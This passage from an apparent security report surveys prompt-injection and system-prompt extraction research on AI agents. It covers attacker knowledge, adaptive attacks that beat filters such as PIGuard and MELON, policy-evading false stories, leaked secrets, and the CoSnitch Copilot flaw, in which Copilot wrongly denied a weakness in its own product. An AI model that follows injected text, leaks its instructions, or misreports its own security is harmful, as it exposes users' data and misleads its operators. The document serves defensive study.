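Because the harness runs every call, it can report actions more reliably than the model. It could add a line to each reply, such as "1 message sent to j.doe@outsider.example". That would work for a mail assistant that sends a few messages a day, but a coding agent may make hundreds of calls, and Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can inspect such long logs effectively. If an attack changes a value, such as an email address, even an honest reply may not reveal it. An assistant that had accepted a false address for the user's lawyer would still write "I sent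 the contract to your lawyer".

### What remains to check

Even when a call uses the correct tool and format, the harness still has to check whether the values are right for the task. It can often compare a recipient or an amount with a trusted record, such as the company directory or the order database. Free text is harder to check because there may be no single correct version to compare it with. In 38 of the 90 cases that Zhang and colleagues built, the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email or a note about a dispute.

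The action may also break a company rule that the tool doesn't enforce. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose tools will cancel a non-refundable reservation without an error if the call is well formed, because the rule against it exists only in a document that the model reads. Ordinary code could check the fare type first and refuse the call, whatever the customer had told the agent.

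Other decisions depend on earlier events, such as which files the assistant has opened, how much it has disclosed, and whether the right person approved the action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore uses a monitor to record messages, tool calls and results, and how each led to the next, so that rules can refer to this history.

All these checks rely on the trusted source being correct. If a thief takes over the lawyer's real mailbox and sends new instructions from it, the message comes from a source that may well have the authority to give them. Zhang and colleagues classify a false claim from an authorised source as misinformation rather than injection. Detecting it usually takes independent evidence, such as a phone call to the lawyer.

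## What an attacker has to know, and how much it helps

An outsider who plants a false address for the lawyer is betting that the employee will soon write to the lawyer, that the assistant will look for the address in the mailbox, and that no approved list or filter will stop the message. Knowing how the assistant works would make the attack more likely to succeed. Protocol knowledge is what an attacker knows about an agent's tools, argument formats, policies, permissions and filters. The more this knowledge helps attackers, the more a company gains by keeping those details private.

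### What there is to know

Each layer has details that an attacker could use against the mail assistant.

| Layer | What the attacker might know | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model the assistant runs on | Practising on the same model first |
| Model | The policy in the system prompt | Making a forbidden request look like a permitted one |
| Permissions | Tool names and arguments | Asking for something the assistant can do |
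| Permissions | Scopes, allow-lists and approval rules | Avoiding calls that the harness will block or hold |
| Filters | Which filters run and what they look for | Wording the text so that it passes |
| Filters | Which destinations the company allows | Choosing somewhere the data can go |

The employee already knows some of this from using the assistant and seeing what it refuses. The outsider usually knows none of it at first, though agents sometimes reveal these details. Researchers also test how much it helps to know the user's name and current task, which are facts about the victim rather than the agent.

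An outsider may not need to know the tool names, because the model already has them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* points out that the agent's context typically contains the tool-calling conventions and the state of the environment, so an injection can get the model to use that information without having to include it. If an email gets the model to send the contract, the model will find `send_mail` and fill in the arguments.

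### What studies assume

Published success rates rest on very different assumptions about the attacker. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes one of the least informed attackers. This attacker doesn't know the user's request or which defence the agent has, if any. It knows only the general kinds of defence in the public literature, and learns how often each injection works. But the program that writes the injections is given the tool calls they are meant to cause, so it knows part of the interface.

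*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests the coding agents Claude Code and Codex against an attacker with partial knowledge. The attacker knows which agent it faces and can inspect the public tool interface, but can't see the private instructions or the safety logic.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue for testing defences against attackers who know the design and have plenty of computing power. Cryptographers have assumed that attackers know the design since Auguste Kerckhoffs stated this rule in 1883, because a design is hard to keep secret for long. The paper also distinguishes three levels of access to the model: an attacker may have its parameters and internal states, only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only the finished text.

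A test with a fully informed attacker shows whether a defence can fail, but most companies will face attackers closer to the uninformed kind. Comparing tests of the two kinds doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the attackers also differ in how many attempts they get and how much of the results they see. A few experiments changed only what the attacker knew.

### The user's name and task

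Debenedetti and colleagues ran one such experiment on AgentDojo in 2024, with GPT-4o as the agent. Their strongest injection was a message that addressed the model and claimed to come from the user. They varied only whether the message named the model or the user, and whether those names were correct.

| Names in the injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
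| Correct model | 44.8% |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Getting both names right added 1.9 percentage points, or about 12 of the 629 cases, which could be chance. One wrong name roughly halved the success rate. An attacker who is unsure should therefore leave the names out. If *p* is the probability of having the right user's name, using it pays only when

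46.1*p* + 23.2(1 − *p*) > 45.8

which requires *p* to be above about 0.987. Wording mattered more than names. When the researchers counted the best of four differently worded injections for each case, the success rate rose by another 10 per cent.

Knowing the user's exact task helped attackers just as little in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. One model wrote injections, another scored the agent's responses, and the search kept the most promising versions. Some injections targeted a single known task, while others had to work across many. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the known-task attacks succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time and the general ones 45.2 per cent. On GPT-5, the rates were 4.5 and 4.7 per cent.

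The skill of the attacking model made a much larger difference. When GPT-5-mini wrote the general injections instead of GPT-5, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2 to 10.7 per cent.

An attacker still seems to need some idea of the kind of work the agent does. The general injections were developed on office, banking and messaging tasks, and against GPT-5 they never succeeded on travel tasks, which weren't used in developing them. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also found that injections work better when they relate to the user's task. Its testing program attacked an agent based on GPT-4.1, with up to 100 runs per user task for each of several attacker goals. The program achieved 70.7 per cent of the goals when it connected the injection to a guess at the user's task, and 44.0 per cent when it didn't.

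How much the user's request leaves open also affects whether an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how completely the user had specified the action. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a static attack succeeded in 43.3 per cent of cases when the user had given every detail, 63.9 per cent when the agent had to look up a value such as an amount, and 87.5 per cent when the user let the content the agent read decide the action, as in "do whatever the print shop's email asks". The last figure comes from only 24 cases, built on four user tasks, but the order of the three rates makes sense. An outsider who knows that an employee delegates in this way doesn't need to override the request, because the employee has already told the assistant to follow the email.

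### The policy

Knowing a company's rules is more useful to someone who wants an exception to them. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM (2025) studied dishonest customers of an airline and a shop. They adapted tasks from τ-bench so that each request broke a rule, such as one against cancelling a non-refundable ticket. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

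Their automated attacker, CRAFT, had the full policy document. One module selected the passages relevant to the request, another planned a false story, a third listed facts to leave out, and a fourth talked to the agent. The researchers compared CRAFT with a cooperative customer who simply asked, and with several general-purpose attacks, including DAN, a well-known chatbot jailbreak. They also removed CRAFT's modules to see what each contributed. The table covers the 20 airline tasks, each run four times, with GPT-4o as both attacker and agent.

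| Attacker | Success on one attempt | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| CRAFT without the list of facts to leave out | 67.5% | 85.0% |
| CRAFT without the policy module | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| CRAFT without the planned story | 46.6% | 60.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Cooperative customer | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| DAN jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

CRAFT's success rate was 27.5 points higher than that of the cooperative customer, who simply asked. Without the policy module, which selects the relevant rules, CRAFT lost 15 of those points. This suggests that selecting the rules accounted for roughly half of the gain. CRAFT also succeeded twice as often as the jailbreak, but that comparison overstates the value of policy knowledge because the jailbreak did worse than simply asking.

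Even that share is uncertain. Removing the planned story lowered the success rate by 23.4 points, so the losses from removing each module separately add up to more than the whole gain. The modules evidently depended on one another, since a story works better when it fits the rules. The 15-point loss also represents only 12 of 80 runs. Extra attempts made up for that loss, since CRAFT without the policy module succeeded on 75.0 per cent of tasks within four attempts, more than the full version did in one.

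In the shop, the researchers added a rule requiring the agent to authenticate the customer before sensitive actions, and gave it a tool for doing so. CRAFT then succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of attempts against GPT-4o. This is probably because the agent may believe a customer who claims to have bought insurance, but knowing that an identity check exists doesn't help anyone pass it. The shop's tasks also differed from the airline's in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

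Other agents followed the rule less reliably. With GPT-4o still as the attacker, the success rate was 15.8 per cent against GPT-4o-mini, 16.7 per cent against DeepSeek-V3, 18.3 per cent against Llama 3.3 and 31.7 per cent against Qwen2.5. The rule was part of the policy the model read, so the agent could skip the check and still act. All five models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

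### Static and adaptive attacks

The effect of knowing the filters and other defences is harder to isolate, because most studies give the attacker both this knowledge and many attempts. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences. For most of them, the reported success rate of static or weak attacks was near zero. Attacks adjusted to each defence raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the 12.

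Against two defences described earlier, marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request, AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with static attacks to 96 per cent with the adaptive one. PIGuard was the most effective filter, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against it 71 per cent of the time.

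These attackers had information that an outsider would lack. When attacking a filter, the program received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. As a group, the participants beat every challenge, but this result doesn't measure how likely any one person was to succeed.

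The test of a defence called MELON comes closest to isolating the effect of knowing about a filter. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and flags a tool call as injected if the agent makes it again. Against an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B, trial and error without explicit knowledge of MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time, cutting failures by about four fifths.

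Ma and colleagues used a much less demanding attack, with six rounds of revision and no knowledge of the defence. The table compares it with AgentDojo's standard static attack. DataFilter is a model that removes injected instructions from tool results.

| Defence | Agent's model | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
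| PIGuard | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| ProtectAI | GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| DRIFT | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

A company that tested PIGuard only with the static attack would have seen a perfect score on all three models. The adaptive attack's success rates are still far below the 71 per cent that Nasr and colleagues reached against the same filter. Their attacker had more information and computing power, but the agents and test cases also differed, so the gap doesn't show how much either advantage helped. In these tests, defences that limit what the agent may do, such as DRIFT, generally held up better than filters.

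In the same study, more knowledge did not always help the attacker. In one variant, the researchers gave the attacking program the reason each injection had failed and internal details of the defence, such as PIGuard's scores. The success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 per cent because the program concentrated on getting past the filter and its text influenced the agent less effectively. A better attacker might have balanced the two aims, as the one that beat MELON seems to have done.

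### Retries and feedback

An attacker who knows nothing about the defences can still try many times. Suppose each email from the outsider has a 0.3 chance of persuading the assistant's model, the resulting call has a 0.5 chance of passing the permission checks, and the outgoing message has a 0.2 chance of passing the filters. If these chances are independent, one email succeeds with probability

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03

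As in the calculation for Opus 4.6, *k* independent emails then have a 1 − 0.97^*k* chance of at least one success.

| Emails sent | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

An attacker who knows more needs fewer attempts. If the outsider learned enough about the filters to raise that pass rate from 0.2 to 0.8, each email would have a 12 per cent chance of succeeding, and 12 emails would give about the same chance of at least one success as 50 did before. This matters most when the attacker gets few attempts, for example because the company blocks a stranger after a few odd messages.

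Real attempts are not independent, and the layers within one attempt can react to the same feature of the text. Wording direct enough to steer the model, for example, is also more likely to trigger a filter, so multiplying the pass rates overestimates the chance of getting past every layer. If one kind of wording suits every layer, multiplying underestimates that chance.

Repeated attempts are also correlated, as the Opus 4.6 results showed. Suppose the 3 per cent is an average over 100 companies, where 30 per cent of emails succeed at ten companies and none succeed at the other 90. After 50 emails to each company, the outsider will almost certainly have succeeded at all ten of the weak ones. That is a success rate of 10 per cent, not the 78 per cent expected if the attempts were independent.

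The CRAFT results show a milder version of this. The DAN jailbreak succeeded in 35.0 per cent of single attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of four would have succeeded on about 82 per cent of tasks. The actual figure was 50.0 per cent, because the jailbreak kept failing on the same tasks. Retries still weakened the defences the researchers tried. Reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each response lowered CRAFT's success rate on the first attempt, but the rate within four attempts still exceeded 80 per cent, averaged over five agents.

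An attacker who learns from each failure can make better attempts later. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each as both attacker and defender. In 21 scenarios, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each round. On the first round, attacks succeeded 0 per cent of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0 per cent against Gemini. By the fifteenth, the rates were 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent. The defenders produced text and structured decisions but ran no real tools, so the rates don't account for permission checks.

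The researchers then removed the attacker's memory in three of the scenarios. With 15 attempts per contest in both cases, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests with memory and in none without it. At least in those scenarios, repeated attempts didn't help without feedback, which is very different from what the simple formula predicts.

Feedback can therefore replace much of the knowledge an attacker lacks at the start, but how much feedback an outsider gets depends on the attack. Someone who redirects payments can count the payments that arrive. Someone who asks for a contract knows the attack worked if the contract arrives. If nothing arrives, they can't tell whether the model ignored the email or a filter stopped the message. In the VeriGrey tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attack program achieved 70.7 per cent of its goals when it could see the agent's tool calls and 59.6 per cent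 when it couldn't.

A dishonest employee gets far more feedback, because the assistant answers every request. A company can reduce this advantage by letting the assistant remember earlier attempts. When Jain and colleagues gave the defender a memory and left the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 per cent.

### Which model the agent uses

An outsider who can't retry an attack against the company's assistant may be able to practise on the same model elsewhere, where the company won't see the failed attempts. This is the main value of knowing which model an agent uses, since addressing the model by name didn't make the attack on AgentDojo more successful.

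Jain and colleagues measured how well such practice carries over to other models by replaying 62 successful attacks, unchanged, three times against each of the three models. The attacks worked again in 67.2 per cent of trials on the model they had originally worked on, but in only 11.8 per cent on the others. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, whereas those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. Practising on a more resistant model may produce attacks that transfer better, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

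Attacks optimised on open models transfer less well to commercial ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested this with text strings that a program had optimised using the parameters of Qwen3-4B. The test included only cases in which the attack had worked at least sometimes on that model.

| Model attacked | Attack built for one task | Attack built for many tasks |
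|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original target) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The attacks kept about half of their effectiveness within the Qwen family and lost nearly all of it outside. They were optimised strings, mostly gibberish, fitted to one model. Attacks in ordinary language may transfer better, as some did in the replay experiment.

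Knowing which model an agent uses can also help an attacker choose where to put malicious text. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing identical text in either a tool's output or its description. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time in the output and 74.6 per cent in the description. GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable to text in the output, where the attack succeeded 54.9 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent in the description.

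Each model's weaker side was fairly consistent across different kinds of work. When the researchers used three of AgentDojo's environments to predict the weaker side in the fourth, they were right 77 per cent of the time. Attacking the predicted side succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 37.5 per cent for always using the output. A few models accounted for most of the difference. Only an attacker who controls a tool has this choice, because someone who can only send email can't change a tool's description.

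The kinds of deception that work also differ between models. In repeated tests by Jain and colleagues, Opus revealed a secret from its instructions in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When the attacker invented an authority for changing a decision, Gemini complied 26 times out of 60 and Opus never did. An attacker who knew which model an agent used could choose a suitable approach, but one who guessed wrong might fail every time.

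Attackers can also reuse what they learn about why attacks work, instead of the attacks themselves. Mao and colleagues built a system that generates an explanation for each successful attack, tests it, and uses the confirmed explanations to write new attacks. It had one attempt at each new test case, against Claude Code and Codex running three Chinese open-weight models. It succeeded 47.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best of five earlier methods.

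When replayed without any learning, the attacks published with the three benchmarks had an average success rate of about 37 per cent. On one benchmark, DTap, they did slightly better than the new system. Anyone can download such attacks, but they came with the test cases they were used on, and a real attacker would have to adapt them to an unfamiliar company.

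## How agents disclose their own rules, and whether secrecy protects them

An attacker adapting a published attack to an unfamiliar company can often get the missing details from the agent itself. Even if the company tries to keep its system prompt, tools and filters private, the agent uses them when responding to users, so its answers and refusals reveal a good deal about them.

### Why the details get out

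Much protocol knowledge was never secret. Tool providers publish documentation for developers, and an MCP server sends its tool list to the clients it accepts. Some vendors also publish their prompts. xAI has released the system prompt of its Grok assistant, and the source code of the coding agents Gemini CLI and Codex CLI is public. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites public collections of prompts that outsiders have extracted from more than 30 other AI products.

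A company's own rules are harder to find, but the model has to read them to follow them. If the mail assistant's system prompt forbids sending contracts outside the company, that rule is in the context window, and the model can quote or paraphrase it as easily as it can quote an email. An instruction to keep the prompt secret makes disclosure less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model can't repeat a rule that exists only in the harness, because it never reads that rule.

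An attacker can still learn about such a rule by watching what it blocks. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) shows that outsiders can closely approximate a hidden filter's policy from its responses, at modest cost. Error messages reveal rules more directly. When the mail service refuses a request because the token lacks a scope, its reply names the missing scope so that honest clients know what to request.

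### How often system prompts leak

According to Serpa and colleagues, Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) found 92.2 per cent of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular purposes) vulnerable to system-prompt extraction. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sent extraction requests collected from public sources to 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their system prompts, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81.0 to 93.5 per cent.

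The researchers didn't have the real prompts to compare with, so they asked the developers they could reach to confirm the leaks. For the rest, they repeated each request ten times and counted a leak only if at least seven answers agreed in meaning and two researchers separately confirmed it. This is a fairly strict test, though a model could in principle produce the same made-up prompt seven times.

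| What the leaked prompts contained | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| The application's task and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as how it calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Passwords, keys and similar secrets | 1.6% |
| Internal rules against jailbreaks and injections | 0.8% |

The 1.6 per cent amounts to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key to a mapping service. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the key at the developer's expense.

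About 52 per cent of the leaking applications had an instruction in their prompt not to reveal the prompt. The applications that didn't leak may have had this instruction more often, so the 52 per cent figure alone isn't enough to judge whether it worked. But only 136 applications didn't leak, and even if all of them had the instruction, about 80 per cent of the applications with it would still have leaked.

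Serpa and colleagues planted the secret themselves to avoid the problem of verification. They gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get each model to reveal the code, and only an exact copy counted. Of the 346 models they could test, 296 revealed the code at least once.

An attacker needs only one disclosure, but the result doesn't show how often a model would leak the code or whether it would leak something that looked more sensitive, such as a password. The list also included cheap models and models made for role-play, which a company is less likely to use for its mail. The 50 models that didn't reveal the code resisted only the methods that the researchers tried.

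### How much of the prompt comes out

A leak can be a word-for-word copy or a rough description, and the difference matters to an attacker who needs a tool's exact name or a spending limit. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100 per cent success rate on 41 commercial models, but it counted a success when repeated attempts produced similar text. Only one model gave its prompt verbatim, while 12 described their rules in detail and the other 28 gave little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

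When the content is that generic, agreement between attempts is weak evidence that the extracted text is the real prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. The researchers reached the models through a programming interface, so some may have had little or no hidden prompt to recover. In tests with known prompts, however, agreement tracked accuracy closely, and the text recovered from Grok was very similar to xAI's published prompt. The study is therefore good evidence that extraction can work, but not that it worked on all 41 models.

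Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested a standard extraction attack on GPT-4o with 150 known prompts. The simplest were character descriptions of about 100 tokens. The most complex came from commercial services and contained tool descriptions, procedures and safety rules, with some running over 4,000 tokens. The attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also recovered less when the service returned only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool calls, as many agents do.

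The researchers then built a stronger attack that recovered a prompt section by section. The recovered text scored 75 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the original, but contained only 31 per cent of the important terms, such as the names of operations and limits on behaviour. On six agents that operate graphical interfaces, the attack recovered between 4 and 77 per cent of these terms. The lowest figure was for an agent with exceptionally wordy tool descriptions. GPT-4o is old, so these percentages may not hold for current models, but a long prompt gives any attacker more to reconstruct.

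### Defences against extraction

The usual defence is to tell the model to keep its prompt secret. In a test of four models from late 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that a simple instruction reduced the similarity between the recovered text and the real prompt by 6 per cent, while a detailed description of known extraction methods reduced it by 18 per cent. Li, Lin and colleagues found that an instruction cut their attack's recovery of important terms from 49.9 to 14.6 per cent, but similarity in meaning fell only from 81.4 to 72.6. This suggests an instruction may protect exact details better than the gist. Li, Lin and colleagues hadn't adapted their attack to the instruction, so a determined attacker might recover more.

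Yang and colleagues compared seven stronger defences on three small open models. Two of the defences replace the prompt's text with learned numerical values that can't be read directly as ordinary language. These two nearly eliminated leaks, with leakage scores between 1 and 2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5 to 7 for defences that only changed the prompt's wording. But the quality of ordinary answers fell from between 6.0 and 7.6 out of ten to between 4.0 and 5.3. The researchers' own method, which keeps the text and adds learned values to strengthen the secrecy instruction, leaked about as little and reduced answer quality less. It requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

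*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which looks for the pattern of an extraction attempt. The defence checks each question on its own, then links similar questions from the same session and classifies the resulting network. This can catch an attacker whose questions look harmless individually. Against two automated attacks that adapted to its responses, exact copies of the prompt leaked in at most 1 per cent of cases and partial copies in at most 9 per cent.

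The false-alarm rate reached 3.4 per cent. The method was also designed to catch attackers who stay in one session, not those who spread their questions over several accounts.

### Rebuilding the data behind a tool

An agent can also give away the contents of a database that nobody outside the company can open. Zang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (August 2026), using agents with ten tools each. One tool searched a collection of 200 records on a subject such as medicine, finance or law. The attacker could ask the agent 200 questions and see only its final answers, which the attacker then used to rebuild the collection.

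The attack recovered an average of 74.3 per cent of the records across six collections when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools. The descriptions helped the attacker write questions that the agent would answer from the right collection. Without them, the attack still recovered 66.3 per cent, so hiding them would have protected only about 8 records per 100.

Ordinary questions revealed much less than the attack did. On the medical collection, the attack recovered 82 per cent of the records, while 200 expert-level medical questions from a public dataset recovered 41 per cent. Even 1,000 of those questions recovered only 53 per cent, because they kept retrieving the same records.

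Filtering for suspicious words only reduced recovery on the medical collection from 82 to 77 per cent. An instruction to refuse extraction requests reduced it to 58 per cent. A model that judged the intent of each question also reduced recovery but couldn't prevent it, because each question looked like a normal request and the purpose was clear only from the whole series.

The collections were small, with one question allowed per record. When the researchers increased a collection to 1,000 records but kept the limit of 200 questions, the share of records recovered fell. Copying a company's 100,000 documents this way would take many more questions, and someone might notice.

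The attack also never went beyond what the user was allowed to read, so a company that uses retrieval trimming still limits its loss. In a survey of 4,626 tools, Zang and colleagues found that 56.2 per cent had no permissions of their own. The employee using the mail assistant gains little from this attack, because they can already open the files. The risk is greater for a business that sells answers from a database but doesn't want customers to have the database itself. It could count how many different records each customer has received and stop providing new ones at a limit, as the guard with a running total did for calendar details.

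### CoSnitch

Besides their instructions and data, agents can reveal weaknesses in the products they are part of. In *CoSnitch* (2026), researchers at the security company Varonis asked Microsoft's Copilot Personal assistant whether a prompt could run without the user submitting it. Copilot answered that this was impossible and gave technical reasons. When the researchers asked about these reasons, Copilot described in one of its explanations an undocumented feature that had once done this, along with the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The feature still worked when the researchers tried it.

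An attacker could have used one flaw to run a prompt in a victim's Copilot session after a single click on a link. Copilot treated the prompt as the user's own, so the prompt could make it read the mail, files and calendar the user had connected. Copilot could then send what it found to an outside server by including it in the address of a web page it requested. A separate flaw let a web page write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page.

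The product didn't confirm that the user had written the prompt, and the user's earlier consent to connect a mailbox covered whatever the prompt asked for. No egress control blocked traffic to the attacker's server. In *Week 35* (2026), the security group Cybersecurity Advisors Network rates the vulnerability's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the flaws, but as an outside company it can see only part of what happens in Copilot.

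Copilot was wrong about its own security, so a model's explanation of how its product works is only a lead that needs checking. The detail about the feature may have come from Copilot's training data instead of its system prompt, in which case removing it from the prompt would have made no difference. Because Copilot Personal is a public product, an attacker could also have asked the same questions from their own account.

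### What a refusal gives away

When Copilot explained why something couldn't be done, the researchers used the explanation to find a way to do it. Developers might therefore prefer a fixed refusal that gives no reason, but an agent often can't correct a failed call without knowing why it failed. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *FORK*.

A guardrail is a model that checks each action an agent proposes and writes a message when it blocks one. For example, it might stop an assistant that handles an employee's email from writing to a stranger. If the message includes the rule that a new recipient must appear in at least two emails, the attacker learns to send a second email naming that recipient. A reminder that the employee asked only for a summary helps the assistant return to its task without revealing a condition the attacker could fake.

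The attacker in the experiment could read every message, alter both the user's requests and the tool results, and make five attempts. The table gives results for one pairing, with Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent and Qwen3-32B as the guardrail.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, with hand-written limits on what to reveal | 39.3% | 60.1% |
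| Explanation, with trained rules | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The hand-written version helped the attacker far more than the user. To train the other version, the researchers repeatedly tested the guardrail against an attacker that learned from its messages, and revised the guardrail's written rules after each round. This removed most of the added risk and let the agent complete more of the user's tasks. The training also changed which actions the guardrail blocked, so the changes to its messages don't explain the whole improvement.

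A further test, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, used the trained rules for blocking in both conditions and changed only the message, which was either a fixed refusal or a trained explanation. The attack success rate was 22.6 per cent with the fixed refusal and 22.1 per cent with the explanations, while the share of tasks completed rose from 60.1 to 86.1 per cent. In this test, withholding the explanations reduced task completion without making attacks less successful. However, the trained rules came from a single training run, and an outsider who can only send an email would normally see none of these messages.

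### The dispute over secrecy

Kerckhoffs's principle, which he wrote for military ciphers, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can quickly change a leaked key, but replacing the whole system is slow and expensive.

The mail assistant's access tokens are secrets that the harness holds and the model never needs to read, and the company can revoke one if it leaks. If a token covers only reading mail, an outsider who knows its exact scopes still can't use it to send any. The model's refusals and the injection classifiers have no such secret protecting them. They fail once an attacker finds wording that gets through, which is easier for someone who knows the rules.

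Supporters of secrecy can argue that companies have to rely on these weaker layers anyway, so they should at least hide the details from attackers. The experiments on protocol knowledge give this some support, since wrong names weakened injections and knowing how a defence worked strengthened them. Wrong guesses can also expose an attacker, because a harness or a security team can notice a call to a tool that doesn't exist or an email citing a policy that the company dropped last year.

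The extraction studies show that a company can't count on this advantage lasting. Their evidence is strongest for the general content of prompts, which most of the tested products revealed when asked in the right way, and weaker for exact details in long prompts. The studies also mostly assume that the attacker can question the agent. An outsider who can't log in to the mail assistant could learn the vendor's standard instructions from another copy of the product, but probably not the rules that this company added.

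It is also unclear how much a stolen prompt helps an attacker. Li, Lin and colleagues found that a simple injection against their GPT-4o chatbot succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time, while one that included the prompt their method had extracted succeeded 76.7 per cent of the time. But they also worded the two injections differently. One of the weaker extraction methods recovered almost none of the important terms, and injections using its text still succeeded 40.7 per cent of the time. Much of the gain must therefore have come from the new wording or from including some plausible text.

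CoSnitch is evidence for both sides. The undocumented feature was dangerous because Microsoft had left it working, and its obscurity didn't keep Varonis from finding it. But secrecy is useful while someone is preparing a fix. The flaws stayed open for about eight months after Varonis reported them, with no known attacks, probably in part because Varonis kept quiet.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a company to publish anything. A company can test its agent against people who have read the whole prompt, fix the weaknesses they find, and still keep the prompt private. Secrecy does harm when it replaces that testing, or when it keeps users and agents from knowing why a legitimate request failed.

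### What to keep out of the prompt

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used security guidance, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or as a security control. Serpa and colleagues report that its list of things to leave out of the prompt includes API keys, database credentials and connection strings. The model doesn't need to see a key, because the harness can attach it after the model has written the call, as it does with the mail assistant's tokens. The leaks that Yang and colleagues found suggest that developers should also leave out private documents, developers' contact details and the addresses of internal services.

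Some rules reveal the thing they protect. If the mail assistant's prompt tells it never to discuss the planned purchase of a particular competitor, anyone who extracts the prompt learns about the purchase. The company could instead put the competitor's name in an outgoing filter, where the model can't repeat it, and restrict the related files to employees who are allowed to know.

The prompt can still include an instruction not to send contracts outside the company, which prevents some mistakes and leaves the harness fewer calls to block. The harness needs its own version of the rule, which should work just as well against an attacker who has read the prompt. Exceptions need the most care. If the prompt allows contracts to be sent out with the legal department's approval, an attacker who has read it will claim to have that approval, so the harness should check the legal department's own records.

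## Documented attacks on deployed agents

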